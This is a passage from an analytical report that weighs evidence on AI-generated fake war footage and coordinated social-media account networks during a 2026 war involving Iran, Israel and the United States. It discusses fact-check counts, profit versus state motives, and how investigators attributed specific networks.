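Counting posts gives much bigger numbers. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), dated 9 March, reports more than 37,000 AI-generated or manipulated items in the first week, which it attributes to a single coordinated pro-Iran campaign. This can be consistent with the Times's 110, because one fake can appear in hundreds of posts, as the Tel Aviv missile video did. If all 110 fakes had appeared in 300 posts each, that would make 33,000 posts, though few of the fakes can have spread that widely. Cyabra's figure of 145 million views averages about 3,900 per item, so the typical item had a small audience.

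The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, counted 1,690 fact-checking articles published by 34 organisations in March 2026 (*Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran*, 2026). Of these, 665 (39 percent) were about the war and 338 (20 percent) were about AI-made content. EDMO does not say how many were about both. At most about half of the war fact-checks could have been about AI-made content, and the actual share must be lower because some of the 338 were about other subjects, including the Hungarian election.

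AI's share of fact-checks was rising before the war. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports EDMO's count for October 2025 as 210 of 1,722 fact-checks, or 12 percent. EDMO (2026) counted 252 of 1,605 in December, or 16 percent. The share reached about 20 percent in January 2026, fell by three points in February and returned to January's level in March. The war changed the subject of the fakes but did not push AI's share above its prewar January level, which suggests that better and cheaper tools explain much of the long-term rise.

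These shares are more informative than the totals, which barely change. The network published between 1,600 and 1,725 articles in each of the three months with an available total, presumably because its members have a fixed number of staff. If so, they would still write about 1,700 articles in a month with ten times as many fakes. EDMO's figures therefore show how fact-checkers divided their time, but not how many fakes circulated.

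AI fakes were also in the minority in two other counts from March. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) listed at least 15 miscaptioned videos about the conflict and eight AI-generated images by 13 March. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) collected 943 claims that 40 fact-checking organisations had examined that month. Of these, 352 concerned military conflict and 313, or a third, involved AI. The largest category was old media in a new context, with 208. ImageWhisperer finds claims through more than 65 searches, mostly in English, so its sample leans towards countries with English-language fact-checkers.

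Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, reports that people passed off old footage as scenes from the war. They used clips of Iranian strikes on Israel from April 2024, October 2024 and June 2025, and of a 2015 explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China. Clips of earlier Iranian strikes are especially hard to catch because the place, the weapon and the attacker are all correct.

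Counts of AI fakes may also be too low, because checking became harder. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* reports that Planet Labs, which runs a large fleet of imaging satellites, lengthened the delay on its high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks. A fact-checker who suspected that a satellite image of a wrecked base was fake then had to wait two weeks for a new picture to compare it with, and by then most of the image's audience had seen it.

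### The pro-Iran slant

The Decoder reports that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda, and attributes this finding to Cyabra, not to the Times's own count. If the finding comes from the study dated 9 March, it is weak evidence about fakes in general, because that study examined a pro-Iran campaign and would naturally find pro-Iran content.

Better support comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, Molden, Hay and Suheimat (2026) had logged 169 false claims about the war by 13 November, up from 151 in the August version, and found that they "overwhelmingly push a pro-Iran agenda". The total is not a count of AI fakes, because NewsGuard counts false claims of any form, and some of the 169 are assertions that an authentic picture is AI-made.

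Iran's government is an obvious suspect when a count leans heavily towards fakes of Tel Aviv in ruins, because Iran benefits from such pictures, but creators who follow demand could produce the same slant. Cesarini, in *Flooding reality*, notes that false stories move towards whatever events hold the public's attention. In March 2026, people often wanted scenes that no camera had recorded. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) attributes a shortage of real footage to military censorship, which kept independent journalists out of the war zones.

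That shortage was probably greater for Iranian successes. American and Israeli aircraft were destroying targets in Iran, and Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) describes official White House accounts posting videos of the strikes. No American aircraft carrier had sunk, so Iran had no genuine footage of one to post. Anyone who wanted such a scene, for money or out of loyalty, had to generate it or reuse footage of another event. Pro-Israel creators had less need to do this, so Iran's supporters would probably have made more fakes even if equal numbers of people supported each side.

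Volunteers would add to the slant without orders from Tehran, because people in many countries oppose the United States or Israel. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes supporters on both sides spreading falsehoods within days of the first strikes, including pro-Iranian accounts that used old videos to exaggerate the damage to Israel.

The slant toward Iran is weak evidence that the state made the fakes. Suppose, for illustration, that Iranian state operations make 10 percent of all war fakes, and 99 percent of theirs favour Iran. Creators and volunteers make the other 90 percent, and 80 percent of theirs favour Iran because that is what their audiences want. About 82 percent of all the fakes would then favour Iran. A pro-Iran fake picked at random would have a 12 percent chance (0.099 divided by 0.819) of being state-made, slightly above the 10 percent chance for any fake. Even if the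 creators and volunteers split evenly between the two sides, the chance would rise only to 18 percent. The slant would be strong evidence of a state role only if people outside government rarely made pro-Iran fakes, and there is no reason to think so.

NewsGuard likewise found that only "a handful" of the false claims started with Iranian state media, and it suggests that American and Israeli bombing may have damaged the state's capacity to produce them. Euronews (2026), however, cites NewsGuard as finding that state-run outlets were spreading a vast number of false claims about Iranian victories to audiences inside Iran. Both findings could be true if the outlets mostly repeated claims that started elsewhere. Timing may also explain the difference, since the war was only a week old when Euronews published. NewsGuard's handful is a minimum for the state's share, because a fake that an official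 posted through an anonymous account would not count as state media.

PolitiFact similarly judged that Iranian disinformation has played a role in the war but is "not the full picture". The slant of the fakes also depends on which posts are counted. EDMO's four most widespread false stories in the EU in March included pro-Israel and pro-American fakes, such as one of Iranian officials fleeing in women's clothes. ASL19's *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War* (2026) found fabricated strikes and military incidents on Persian-language social media, some supporting the Islamic Republic and others opposing it. A count based on English-language posts will miss much of the material aimed at Iranians, which the Iranian government's opponents, including Israel, have most reason to invest in.

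### Earlier wars and natural disasters

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran offers a partial comparison. EDMO (2025) counted 212 fact-checks about it in June, 14 percent of that month's total, and reported a major increase in AI-generated disinformation. That is about 12 a day from the start of the war on 13 June to the end of the month, compared with 21 a day in March 2026. BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* found that one AI image, showing dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, had 27 million views.

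There is much less evidence on the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. CONVEX covers the period, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts were especially over-represented among viral ones in mid-2025. But they did not sort posts by subject, so their data give no separate figure for that conflict or for the June war. A similar spike appeared in mid-2024, and there are so few viral posts a month that a handful of popular fakes on any subject could cause one. ImageWhisperer's sample contains 189 claims aimed at South Asia in March 2026, second only to the Middle East. That was ten months after the ceasefire, and the number is high partly because many Indian fact-checkers publish in English. The Quint and the Press Trust of India alone reviewed 138 of the 943 claims.

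AI fakes also appear after natural disasters, which are a useful control because they draw huge audiences but involve no enemy state that wants to look strong. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and the next day Full Fact published a check on an AI video that seemed to show it from above. During the Los Angeles wildfires in January 2025, an image of a supercar surrounded by flames circulated. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues include both among the fakes that drew at least a million views, along with an image of the Burj Khalifa on fire.

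None of these sources gives a count of every AI fake about a single disaster, but two allow a comparison between conflict and disasters. Of the 112 AI-related fact-checks that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, 20 concerned violent unrest, conflict or war, and 15 concerned accidents, disasters or emergencies. Some may be in both groups, because most covered two to four subjects. ImageWhisperer's figures for March 2026 show a much larger gap, with 352 claims about military conflict and 27 about disasters, but these include claims unrelated to AI.

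The two ratios differ mainly because of the periods they cover. Full Fact's fifteen months included several disasters and only the first month of the 2026 war, whereas ImageWhisperer's single month was the height of that war. Full Fact also favours checking claims that matter to people in Britain. It found similar numbers of war and disaster fakes, which shows that people regularly make AI fakes of dramatic events without state involvement. The wartime surplus is not evidence that states are responsible, because a war lasts longer than a hurricane, attracts partisans, and gives creators a new event to fake each night. Separating these causes would require counting the fakes about a war and a disaster that drew similar attention, and sorting them by who made them.

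### Makers and motives

Almost none of the counts sort fakes by who made them. Fact-checkers need to show that a picture is false, and they can use a reverse-image search or a watermark to do that without finding out who made it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues could identify some of the people who spread the fakes in their sample, including politicians' supporters, celebrities, scammers and openly satirical accounts. They note that even platforms with private account data often struggle to identify the owners of accounts that hide them. They think at least some of the partisan content probably came from teams working for money, and cite a BBC investigation into similar videos.

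The fact-checkers were often unsure whether AI was involved at all. They were certain in only 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in another 13. Their judgments on the other 66 ranged from "very likely" to "possible", and any count of AI fakes that includes those cases depends on these judgments.

ImageWhisperer publishes a table of "likely intent", in which political manipulation leads with 457 claims and engagement bait has 92. These counts don't establish that politics outweighs profit, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google AI model, assigned the labels without access to payment records or account ownership. A fake of a burning Tel Aviv looks political whether a government or a profit-seeking user posted it. EDMO says only that the March fakes were likely driven by ideology as well as by money.

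An account's history can sometimes point to a profit motive. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst who compiles false war posts daily, told Tuquero that some accounts change their identities to suit the latest crisis, which is one sign of that motive. Hagin didn't say how many accounts do this, so their share of the fakes can't be estimated from his description.

One case did have a link to a government. The Decoder reports that Der Spiegel removed several images from its coverage of Iran because they were very likely AI-generated. The images came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other German outlets, including Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, were also affected. An Iranian photographer admitted to feeding images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply chain without labelling them as such. The admission establishes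 where some of the pictures came from, but not whether the Guards made the AI images or asked anyone to place them in the German press.

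## Coordinated account networks with no known owner

Counting fakes rarely reveals who is behind them, so several research teams look for groups of accounts that seem to share an operator. This can link thousands of posts to one operator without revealing who that operator is or what they want.

### How investigators find a network

ISD's analysts started with a few suspicious accounts that they found in X's "For You" feed, which an algorithm fills for each user. They noted each account's handle, creation date, badge and stated location, then used software that collects posts in bulk to see which accounts reposted one another. They added new accounts with the same habits to their list and looked for identical posts that several accounts had published within a short time.

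X made part of this work easier in November 2025, when it launched its "About this account" panel. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the panel shows the country or region an account operates from, how often it has changed its username, whether it connects through the web or a particular country's app store, and when it got its badge.

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Accounts created on the same day may have been made in one batch, but a war also makes many real people sign up at once. An operator may rename an account to keep its followers under a new identity, but people also rename accounts they have bought or grown tired of. Identical text may come from a script, or from supporters of a charity that asked them to paste a message.

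Location is especially unreliable. Fortune (2025) noted that the new panel placed Hank Green, an American YouTuber, in Japan, and that travel or a VPN (software that routes a connection through another country) could put other accounts in the wrong place. According to Social Media Today, Bier acknowledged that X had estimated locations from an outdated database, and he promised a fix that would make the panel almost perfectly accurate. But even accurate connection records show the location of a VPN's server, not its user. This matters most for Iran, which blocks X, so ordinary users there need a VPN to reach it.

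Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, turned the search into a calculation. They took 4.5 million posts by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from October to December 2023, and compared accounts by the users they reposted and by their hashtags, links, words and images. For each of these five features, they described an account as a list of numbers, one per item, with more weight on items that few others used. The similarity of accounts u and v is then

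s(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when both accounts use the same items in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring 1 in 100,000 pairs for each feature, joined the linked accounts into groups and dropped groups of fewer than six. That left 11 groups with 541 accounts, all linked by shared reposting targets or near-identical wording. Because the cut-off is a fixed share of pairs, the method would pick out the most similar accounts in any large collection, even one in which nobody had planned anything together.

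The 11 groups had different purposes. Members of one pasted a Quaker lobbying organisation's call for a ceasefire. Others promoted the peace messages of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community or asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza. The largest group mostly reposted two accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, but Elmas and colleagues would not call it state-sponsored without further evidence.

They also checked 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted. Twelve were misleading, all from three groups. GPT 5.2, an OpenAI model, screened the posts and a researcher checked only the twelve it had flagged, so the true number could be higher. The count also leaves out a group that pasted a contested claim about a hospital explosion instead of reposting it. Even so, most of the groups were spreading opinions, prayers and appeals. Volunteers act together as readily as paid staff, so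 coordination alone doesn't show that a network is paid.

### Two pro-Iran networks on X

ISD's study covers 28 February to 27 March 2026, the first month of the war. It describes two networks, which ISD named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 23 | 18 |
| Views in the month | 772 million | Over 370 million |
| Reposts received | 3 million | 410,000 |
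| Share of the network's own reposts that went to fellow members | 82% | 91% |
| Premium badges | Nearly two-thirds bought one since February | All had one; 82% got it in February or March |
| Renamed accounts | 80% since the war began | All, in March |
| Apparent location | West Asia, including Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen | 14 of 18 in South or Southeast Asia |

Most BRICS4CLICKS accounts posed as news outlets from countries such as Iran, Russia, China or North Korea. Verified4War mixed supposed news accounts with names like "USA ARMY NEWS" and parodies of Kim Jong Un and of Iran's new supreme leader. Its main account, "Times of Iran News", dated from 2021 and had changed its name 69 times.

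The high rates of internal reposting are good evidence of coordination, but they don't explain the size of the audience. Verified4War's members reposted "Times of Iran News" nearly 300 times, which was 35 percent of all their reposts, so they made only about 850 reposts in the month. Their own posts received 410,000. At most, the internal reposts gave new posts an early push. ISD attributes the reach to X's algorithm and to large accounts. It counted more than 2,000 occasions on which accounts with over 50,000 followers shared or replied to BRICS4CLICKS posts.

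The groups that Elmas and colleagues found mostly promoted accounts that got little attention from anyone else. One reason for the contrast may be that ISD took its seed accounts from the "For You" feed, so it could only find networks that X's algorithm was already promoting and would have missed those with no audience.

The Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS content, as did Iranian state-media staff, Russian state-television personalities and Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna. Accounts tied to Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned influence operation, reposted it too. George Galloway, a former British MP who has contributed to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and the Russian philosopher Alexander Dugin engaged with Verified4War. These reposts show that the content suited both governments, but they are weak evidence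 of who produced it, because an official running a covert network would have good reason not to draw attention to it from an embassy account. ISD found no other sign of state backing and could not tell whether the operators wanted money or believed in the cause.

ISD does not say how many of the billion views went to AI fakes. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post, with more than 16 million views, listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. An AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv drew more than 11 million views but was labelled as AI-made. Unlabelled fakes of captured American soldiers and downed jets drew millions more. About 200 posts linking the war to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew 17.7 million. Verified4War had its biggest success with posts about a false rumour that Netanyahu had died, which drew 43 million views.

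### What the two networks could have earned

At Graham's estimate of $8 to $12 per million verified impressions, 772 million views would have earned BRICS4CLICKS at most about $6,200 to $9,300 for the month, or $270 to $400 per account. Verified4War would have earned at most $3,000 to $4,400, or $165 to $250 per account.

If only 0.8 percent of those views came from Premium subscribers, matching their share of X's users, BRICS4CLICKS would have earned $49 to $74. That is less than one month of Premium for the roughly 15 accounts that had bought badges, at the $8 a month X charged American users in 2025. But the dating provocateur Robby Lefkowitz's experience suggests that some accounts earn far more than Graham's rate. At $40 per million views of any kind, roughly what his biggest post may have earned, BRICS4CLICKS would have made about $31,000.

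Whether the money was enough to motivate anyone depends on how many people shared it. If they earned $6,200, one person running all 23 accounts would have made more than 40 times Pakistan's monthly minimum wage, while 23 people would have made about twice that wage each. At the low estimate, X's payments could not have been the reason to continue, though people might have started because they expected more. The operators may also have planned to sell the accounts, which together had almost a million followers.

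Some of this money may never have been available, because X's March rule on unlabelled AI war videos may have stopped payments to some of the accounts, and X removed many of the accounts altogether. The badges don't show whether an account was run for profit or propaganda either. A creator needs Premium to get paid, but a propagandist would buy it too, because a blue tick makes an account called "USA ARMY NEWS" look official.

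### Cyabra's 145 million views

Cyabra is much more confident that it found a state campaign. It describes the activity as "Iran-driven" and says that tens of thousands of fake accounts generated the 145 million views. Its own figures do not support that description. The 145 million views are for all content that promoted Iran's story in the war's first week, including posts by accounts that Cyabra considered genuine. Fake accounts were 19 percent of the accounts in the discussion, and their content had just over 18 million "potential views", about 12 percent of the total. Potential views usually means the number of people who could have seen a post, so the actual number of views may be lower.

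The evidence of coordination consists of repeated videos, near-identical captions, recurring hashtags and bursts of posting. On 5 March, 1,053 posts appeared at 07:00 UTC and 1,191 at 11:00, five to six times the average of about 190 an hour (37,000 posts over eight days). A bot network or a major news event could produce such peaks, and Cyabra does not compare them with ordinary users' activity in the same hours.

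Cyabra attributes the campaign to Iran mainly because it resembles campaigns that followed Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. The new and earlier campaigns all portrayed Iran as winning and used the hashtag #israelterroriststate. People who support Iran or oppose Israel could post the same things without working for a government. Cyabra also cites a TikTok account that claimed to be in Los Angeles, which Cyabra says was in Iran without explaining how it determined this. The account resumed posting when the war began, after months of silence. Its captions seemed to include the prompts used to generate the videos. Accounts not run by a government also do both of these things.

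This way of naming campaigns predates the 2026 war. *Iranian TikTok Campaign Seeks to Shape War Perceptions Using AI* (2025), from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, sorts AI videos from the June 2025 war into five themes and treats them as part of Iran's information warfare without tracing any account to Iran. It attributes the videos' use of Farsi, Arabic, Hebrew, English and East Asian languages to a calculated strategy, but the mix could equally come from many unconnected creators, each posting in their own language.

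### Iranian women soldiers on TikTok

In late February 2026, new TikTok accounts began posting AI-generated videos of women in flight suits and Revolutionary Guard uniforms, standing beside fighter jets and saying "Habibi, come to Iran", a play on a popular travel trend. *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, by the security company Alethea, reports that the accounts drew 25 million views within days.

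The evidence of coordination is strong. Most of the accounts were created around February, and many had names that were variations on "Fatimah" or random strings of letters. All used the same caption, "People of Iran raise their voices for freedom, justice, and human rights". Some had hundreds of thousands of followers within days of opening, while others had no followers but millions of likes. The videos had many near-identical comments, such as "Iran strong".

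Alethea calls this "an apparent information operation" and suggests that the accounts were trying to take over the language of Iranian dissidents, since they also used the hashtag #WomanLifeFreedom from the 2022 protests. But it says that who runs the accounts is unsettled because they contain too little information about their owners. Its argument for an Iranian role is that the videos began to spread as American military operations started, but someone chasing views would have had the same reason to begin then.

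Alethea and Cyabra both sell detection services. Alethea's study repeatedly promotes its product, Artemis, and lists the industries that such campaigns might threaten. That is no reason to doubt its observations about usernames and captions, but detection services are easier to sell when the threat is a hostile state rather than a spammer.

There is a good commercial explanation for the videos. *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), published by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es a month before the war, identified 550 TikTok accounts with more than 5,800 AI videos of protests linked to 18 countries. One of their captions matched, word for word, the one Alethea found on the soldier videos. The phrase looked as if it had been stolen from dissidents, but it was already a stock caption in the business of making fake protest videos.

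A person who ran at least three of these accounts told Maldita.es that operators choose a country from the news, generate videos of marches there, and may gain 50,000 followers in three or four days. Once an account is large enough, they can sell it or join TikTok's payment programme, which the person said might bring in $1,000 to $1,500 a month. Maldita.es found the same signs of coordination as Alethea, including matching creation dates, similar usernames and shared profile pictures. One account supported both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours.

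The shared caption does not prove that the same people made both sets of videos, because anyone can copy a caption. The soldier accounts had also posted only soldiers and other pro-regime material, whereas the accounts Maldita.es reported on changed subjects. But the soldier accounts were a few weeks old, so they would hardly have had time to change.

TikTok removed 52 of the soldier accounts for spam, fake engagement and breaches of its AI rules. It said they did not appear to belong to a covert influence operation and suggested that some users wanted views and income, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*. TikTok's judgment carries extra weight because it can see login and device records that Alethea cannot. But it also has an incentive to blame spam, which is less embarrassing for a platform than a foreign government's campaign.

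The videos would be odd government propaganda. ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026) describes one soldier eating a burger while driving and many others without the headscarf that Iranian law requires. Iran also bars women from combat. Still, the theme later suited the state. Euronews' *Iran parades armed women in streets as questions over AI videos grow* (2026) describes footage from late April that appeared to show armed women parading with the Revolutionary Guard in several cities. The parades came about two months after the first TikTok videos, so they show that the government liked the idea but not that it made the clips.

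Tuquero reports that "Jessica Foster", an AI-generated American soldier pictured with Trump, gained a million Instagram followers and directed them to a page selling fetish content.

### Crying American soldiers

Cyabra's second investigation, which ran to 23 March, covered 47 fake accounts whose videos showed military funerals, desperate American soldiers and grieving children. They drew more than 40 million views. Cyabra saw this as an attempt to make it look as if America was failing. It called one account a sleeper because it had posted funny AI videos of children before it began posting about the war and gained 17 million views.

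An account that follows trends could also have that history. Maldita.es found accounts that moved between AI babies and AI protests, and the protests drew the larger audience. Cyabra reasons that identical dialogue across dozens of accounts came from a small set of shared prompts. That is plausible, but creators also get prompts from the tutorials and guides they sell each other. Tuquero's 11 crying-soldier accounts belong to the same genre, and some were clearly trying to sell something.

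Another security company, dotNex, interpreted similar videos in almost the opposite way. Its *Influence Operations on TikTok During the Iran War* (2026) describes 110 fake-soldier accounts as an effort to make Americans accept the war and to project high morale. Cyabra thought that weeping soldiers would make the United States look beaten, while dotNex thought they would win sympathy for the troops. If one kind of video can serve both aims, its content is weak evidence of who made it.

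dotNex's study found more informative traces. Several accounts had posted the same Indonesian text about a volcanic eruption in November 2025 with US Army hashtags attached, which suggests that they shared a template and started before the war. Others showed Chinese-language labels, and dotNex inferred that the operation was likely Chinese-linked, though not a confirmed state one. The labels it reproduces are in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong rather than mainland China. About 30 percent of the 33 female-soldier accounts later began selling products.

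The operators had little success, whatever their aim. Their 52,138 posts drew 3.9 million views, an average of 74 each. Either an influence campaign with a budget or a business that needed to cover its costs would probably have changed its methods. The posts were so cheap to make that they may have been worth trying in case one went viral.

### The networks against the predictions

Creators seeking profit can be expected to support any side that draws an audience and to change subjects with the news, while states and volunteers can be expected to stay with one cause. The table applies this expectation to the networks above and to an earlier one that DFRLab found in the first eleven days of the 2023 Israel-Hamas war. Elmas and colleagues report that this earlier network had more than 25 accounts, many of which claimed to be in India, and that it switched between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian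 posts.

| Network | Sides taken | Before the war | Evidence of a state role | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS4CLICKS | Iran's | Unknown | Reposts by officials | Unclear |
| Verified4War | Iran's | Main account had many identities | Attention from pro-Russian figures | Money, weakly |
| Cyabra's first wave | Iran's | One account dormant for months | Shared message and hashtag | Probably a mixture |
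| Cyabra's second wave | Against the US | One account posted AI comedy | Resemblance to earlier campaigns | Money |
| Iranian women soldiers | Iran's, with protest hashtags | Most accounts were new | Theme and timing | Money |
| dotNex's soldiers | Sympathetic to US troops | Some accounts already active | Chinese-language labels | Money, perhaps for hire |
| 2023 network | Both | Unknown | None reported | Money |

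Verified4War seems more likely to have been run for profit. Its accounts asked questions such as "do you support Iran becoming a nuclear state", which are an easy way to collect replies, and its main account's 69 names suggest that it had tried many identities. BRICS4CLICKS is harder to place. Its accounts posted heavily, mocked Jewish people and, in at least one case, praised Nazi Germany. This behaviour fits both committed antisemites posting unpaid and people posting for money who had learned that outrage attracts views.

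Both networks took only one side, but this is limited evidence of their operators' beliefs because ISD found members by following reposts. If the same operators also ran pro-Israel accounts, those accounts would have no reason to repost the pro-Iran ones, and ISD would miss them. Bier's example of Pakistani operators who posed as both Iranians and Israelis came from X's own records, not from reposts. A pro-Iran network may also be run from outside Iran. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that 31 hacked accounts called "Iran War Monitor", which posted AI videos of strikes on Israel, were traced to Pakistan.

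The networks may not belong to a single category. Alimardani told PolitiFact that accounts spreading the Iranian government's message with AI could belong to genuine sympathisers or to contractors. dotNex suggests that the soldier accounts it describes came from an account farm, a business that builds up accounts and then sells or rents them to whoever pays. If a government bought the accounts, their usernames and reposts would look the same before and after the sale.

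According to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, existing members stopped earning under the old revenue-sharing scheme on 7 September 2026 and must apply to join its replacement. If any accounts from the two networks survived X's removals, comparing their posting rates before and after that date would give better evidence of whether the payments motivated their operators than anything visible in March.

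## Operations traced to governments

Investigators have tied a handful of operations to governments, usually because they had evidence beyond posting habits. For instance, some accounts in one network ran on phones set up in Iran, and a presenter at another outlet had worked for a senior Iranian official. But the most firmly attributed operations did not have the largest audiences, and several of them produced little fake war footage.

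### The Revolutionary Guard's invented Scots and Texans

In a study published on 11 March 2026, eleven days after the first strikes on Iran, Murray and Linvill counted at least 62 accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard. The Jerusalem Post lists 61, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. Thirteen of the accounts posed as Latina women from Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, and attacked Trump and American immigration enforcement. The rest claimed to be Scottish, English or Irish, often under names such as Lucy or Fiona. They opposed the Labour government and the royal family, and supported Scottish independence or Irish reunification.

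X's location panel placed these accounts in Europe or the United States, as it would if their operators used VPNs. But five accounts connected through X's "Iran Android App" and ten through its "West Asia Android App", and a VPN does not normally change which app store a phone uses. Instagram's data placed eight of the nine Instagram accounts in Iran. Using a VPN to reach X from Iran is not suspicious, but someone who posts from an Iranian phone as Fiona from Scotland is lying about who they are. One supposedly British account also copied another's post and left a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag, according to *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The writer was most likely switching between Persian and English keyboards.

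None of these signs shows that the operators worked for the Guard in particular. But Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, where Murray and Linvill work, had studied an earlier network on X that posted about Scottish independence and had nearly 250,000 followers. The Hub judged that network to be "operated by or on behalf of" the Guard, and the new accounts took up the same theme. The evidence that the operators were in Iran is strong, but the link to the Guard seems to depend more on the new accounts' resemblance to the earlier network.

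The accounts seem unlikely to have been run for profit. X does not pay creators in Iran, and the accounts' new material was a poor way to attract views. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, accounts that had been posting about Scotland or Texas were posting Iranian war propaganda, and some praised Khamenei as a martyr. Profit-seekers also change subjects overnight, but these three campaigns, which had different audiences, all turned to the same message, one that few of their followers can have wanted. Murray and Linvill concluded that Iran felt its survival was at stake and used every account it had, including those badly placed to influence American or Israeli opinion.

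AI had only a small part in this. Many of the profile pictures were AI-generated or stolen, and Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* mentions several AI images and false videos about the strikes. One image supposedly showed a wrecked American base in the Middle East. The researchers found no sign that a language model had written the text, and some posts contained mistakes typical of people. Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns build such accounts by hand and work their way into online communities before pushing an Iranian agenda.

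Murray and Linvill called the network's reach relatively limited and counted its reposts in the thousands. By comparison, BRICS4CLICKS, whose owner nobody has identified, received three million reposts in one month with 23 accounts. The X accounts in Murray and Linvill's network had published 59,403 original posts, about 1,260 each, but many of these came before the war and had nothing to do with it. X has since suspended most of these accounts.

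Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, announced in May that thousands of Guard-affiliated accounts had gone offline across 19 countries between February and April. They included the Guard's main X account, which had more than 150,000 followers. Europol said the material included AI-generated videos glorifying the Guard. The Guard's designation as a terrorist organisation on 19 February gave police a legal basis to act against its propaganda, whether or not it was false, without identifying the people behind it.

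### Explosive Media's cartoons

Explosive Media reached far more people. It began posting one-minute Farsi videos on Telegram and Instagram on 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire in that year's war, but they drew little attention. On 7 March 2026 it switched to English and AI-generated Lego-style figures. RRM Canada found that Russian and Iranian state media, including RT and an Iranian radio account, promoted the first of these videos on X within 12 hours. The outlet then opened accounts on TikTok, where it got the most views, and on half a dozen other services.

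The Canadian analysts traced Explosive Media to an Iranian official, Saeed Jalili, through a presenter who appears in more than twenty of its Farsi videos, including the earliest. On 17 March, the outlet's Instagram account named a user who strongly resembles him as a collaborator on a Lego video, which Instagram allows only with that user's consent. In 2024 this user worked on Jalili's social media team while Jalili was running for president. Jalili lost that election and represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025 the man appeared on one of Jalili's Telegram accounts and told its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

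Each step is reasonable, but together they don't show that the state ordered or paid for the videos. A job on a losing election campaign is not a government post, and a politician may promote a former helper's new project for free. RRM Canada's summary says the analysts "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but its assessment says the outlet is "likely linked" to Jalili, and the evidence supports only the second claim. Explosive Media denied any state link but later admitted to the BBC that the regime is a "customer". That admission is stronger evidence than anything the analysts found, but it doesn't identify which videos the government bought.

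RRM Canada's analysts use "users" and "views" interchangeably, which makes their audience figures hard to interpret. They estimate that at least 83 million users watched the videos in March 2026, but later give 83 million as the total number of views. If it is the number of views, and each viewer watched four videos, the audience was about 21 million people. The analysts also say the true audience was likely 200 million users, reasoning that platforms often removed the videos, but they show no calculation for that number.

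Accounts with Russian or Iranian internet addresses supplied only 4.38 percent of the 83 million views, or about 3.6 million. State media may have helped spread the first video, but people elsewhere made the series popular. The British broadcaster GB News drew many views when it shared one of the videos on TikTok with a caption crediting Iranian state television. The 4.38 percent is a minimum for official promotion, since a government can post through a VPN, and it does not show who paid for the videos.

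The analysts say the series is probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026. BRICS4CLICKS had 772 million views on X in the same month, so the ranking holds only if it excludes networks without a known state sponsor.

These views don't count toward the audience for fake war footage, because viewers don't mistake a Lego Trump for real footage, though the cartoons may still give the impression that Iran is winning. RRM Canada also reports that a growing number of imitators are making similar videos, so the Lego style no longer indicates who made a video.

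### PRISONBREAK and the bombing of Evin Prison

Fittarelli and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, gave the name PRISONBREAK to a network of 53 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Linvill, who co-wrote the study of the Guard's accounts, had found the first 37 with his team.

There is strong evidence that one professional team ran the accounts. Almost all of them date from 2023 but were nearly idle until January 2025, after which they published 99.5 percent of their posts. About half registered with the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Activity rose at about nine in the morning, Israeli time, and fell off after six in the evening, when volunteers with jobs would be more likely to post.

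The case centres on the fake clip of the prison gate blowing apart. The researchers reconstructed the day's events from the posts' timestamps and Human Rights Watch's timing of the strikes.

| Tehran time, 23 June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The first strike hits the prison |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account reports an explosion there |
| 12:05 | Another PRISONBREAK account posts the fake video of the gate |
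| 12:06 | The earliest video from an unconnected user that the researchers could find appears on X |
| 12:09 | A separate pro-Israel account posts an AI video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | The last strike |
| 12:36 | PRISONBREAK accounts begin urging residents to go and free the prisoners |

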